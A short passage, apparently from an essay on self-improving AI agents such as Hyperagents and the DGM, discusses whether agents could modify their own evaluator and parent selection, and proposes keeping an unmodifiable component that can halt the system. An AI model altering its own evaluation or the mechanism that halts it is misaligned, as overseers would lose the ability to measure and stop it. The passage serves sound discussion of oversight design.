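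The evaluator may not stay fixed either. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues say that fixing the evaluation and the choice of parents makes the experiments safer and more stable, but they also list it as a limitation and describe letting agents change both as a promising direction. The DGM's designers, some of whom also worked on *Hyperagents*, had suggested keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it could evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. A system could combine these ideas by letting agents change how they measure progress on a task but not the part that can halt them.
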